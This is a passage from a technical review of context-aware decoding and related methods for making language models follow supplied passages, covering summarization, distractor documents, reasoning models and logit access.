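Khandelwal and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so CAD could not gain simply by making the summaries less random. With Llama-3-70B, CAD at $\alpha = 0.5$ slightly lowered consistency on CNN and Daily Mail articles (from 91.4 to 91.0) and on XSum (from 85.3 to 84.3). They used a different measure of consistency and a much larger model than Xu, but the result supports the suspicion that CAD's gains in Xu's tests came from reduced randomness.

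CAD did help on TofuEval, where the model summarizes what a dialogue says about a given topic. Consistency rose from 76.7 to 83.2 overall and from 61.2 to 73.6 for minor topics. AdaCAD did better than CAD on all three datasets, which suggests that a fixed strength does not suit long outputs.

Extra documents can also weaken CAD. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues added passages from four other questions to each prompt. CAD's average gain over sampling shrank from 2.9 points to 0.3, while Instructive Decoding still gained 2.9. This is probably because Instructive Decoding keeps the passages in its comparison prompt, so the contrast boosts irrelevant names less. Five passages are a short context for current models, so the effect on very long prompts is uncertain.

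A model given several documents may also need less help to avoid adopting a false answer from one of them. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted the false answer less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This creates a problem for CAD, which appends every generated token to both prompts. With $r$ for the reasoning, the contrast at the final answer is

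$$\log p(y \mid c, x, r) - \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is Two", "Two" will be nearly certain with or without the passage. The contrast is then close to zero, even if the passage supports "Three". To correct the answer, CAD would have to act while the model is still reasoning.

By then, the passage's influence may already have entered the comparison prompt. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how quickly this can happen. They took reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written after reading a false medical claim, cut it off at various points and moved it to a prompt without the claim. In the median case, the false answer reached a probability of one half after 35% of the reasoning, compared with 72% when the model had read a bare assertion instead of a claim. The sample was small, with 20 chains of each type, and included only reasoning that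 had led to the false answer without mentioning the added sentence.

Leaving the reasoning out of the comparison prompt would preserve the contrast, but CAD would then amplify whatever the reasoning concluded, including its mistakes. A steering vector avoids this problem because it needs no comparison prompt, but it would shift the activations at thousands of reasoning tokens, and a strength tuned on short answers might be too high.

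There is little direct evidence on how CAD performs with models trained to produce long reasoning. Lee and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode in both of their studies. Gema and colleagues found that CAD had mixed effects when they prompted Llama-3 models to reason step by step on MuSiQue, but those models had not been trained to produce long reasoning.

Changing the prompt may help more than changing the decoding. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason from a document, then replaced it with a version that supported a different answer. When the models continued from their old reasoning, they repeated the outdated conclusion in 66 to 87% of cases. They followed the current document far more often when a new request supplied the old reasoning as ordinary text, followed by the document. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining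 facts, the share of cases in which gpt-oss-20b followed the document rose from 24% to 78%. Having the models reason again also resolved most conflicts, but telling them to verify the old reasoning did not.

### Access to logits and activations

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its logits and change its activations, so both kinds of methods work on models such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and gpt-oss. Xu released an implementation of CAD built on the Hugging Face library for running open models. Fixed vectors like ITI's need no special software once they are stored as biases in the weights.

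Jiang and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude as examples of commercial services that return only text, which rules out their method and CAD. Wu and colleagues were able to collect the log-probabilities of the tokens GPT-4 wrote, so access to it was not quite that limited in 2024. But CAD also needs the probabilities of alternative tokens under both prompts. A list of the few most likely tokens might be enough when it includes both candidate answers. It would fail in a case like "metre", which was far too unlikely under GPT-2's comparison prompt to appear on such a list.

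Reasoning models add another obstacle because, as Linzmayer and Elhadad note, frontier providers withhold the full reasoning. An outside developer can't append hidden tokens to a second prompt, so they couldn't apply CAD during the reasoning even if the service returned probabilities for the visible answer.

Answers can still be checked against the passage using text alone, at least when they are short and free-form. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive repairs with new samples, prompting the model to answer only from the passage. This version scored 3.0 points below the full method on average but beat CAD and every other baseline.
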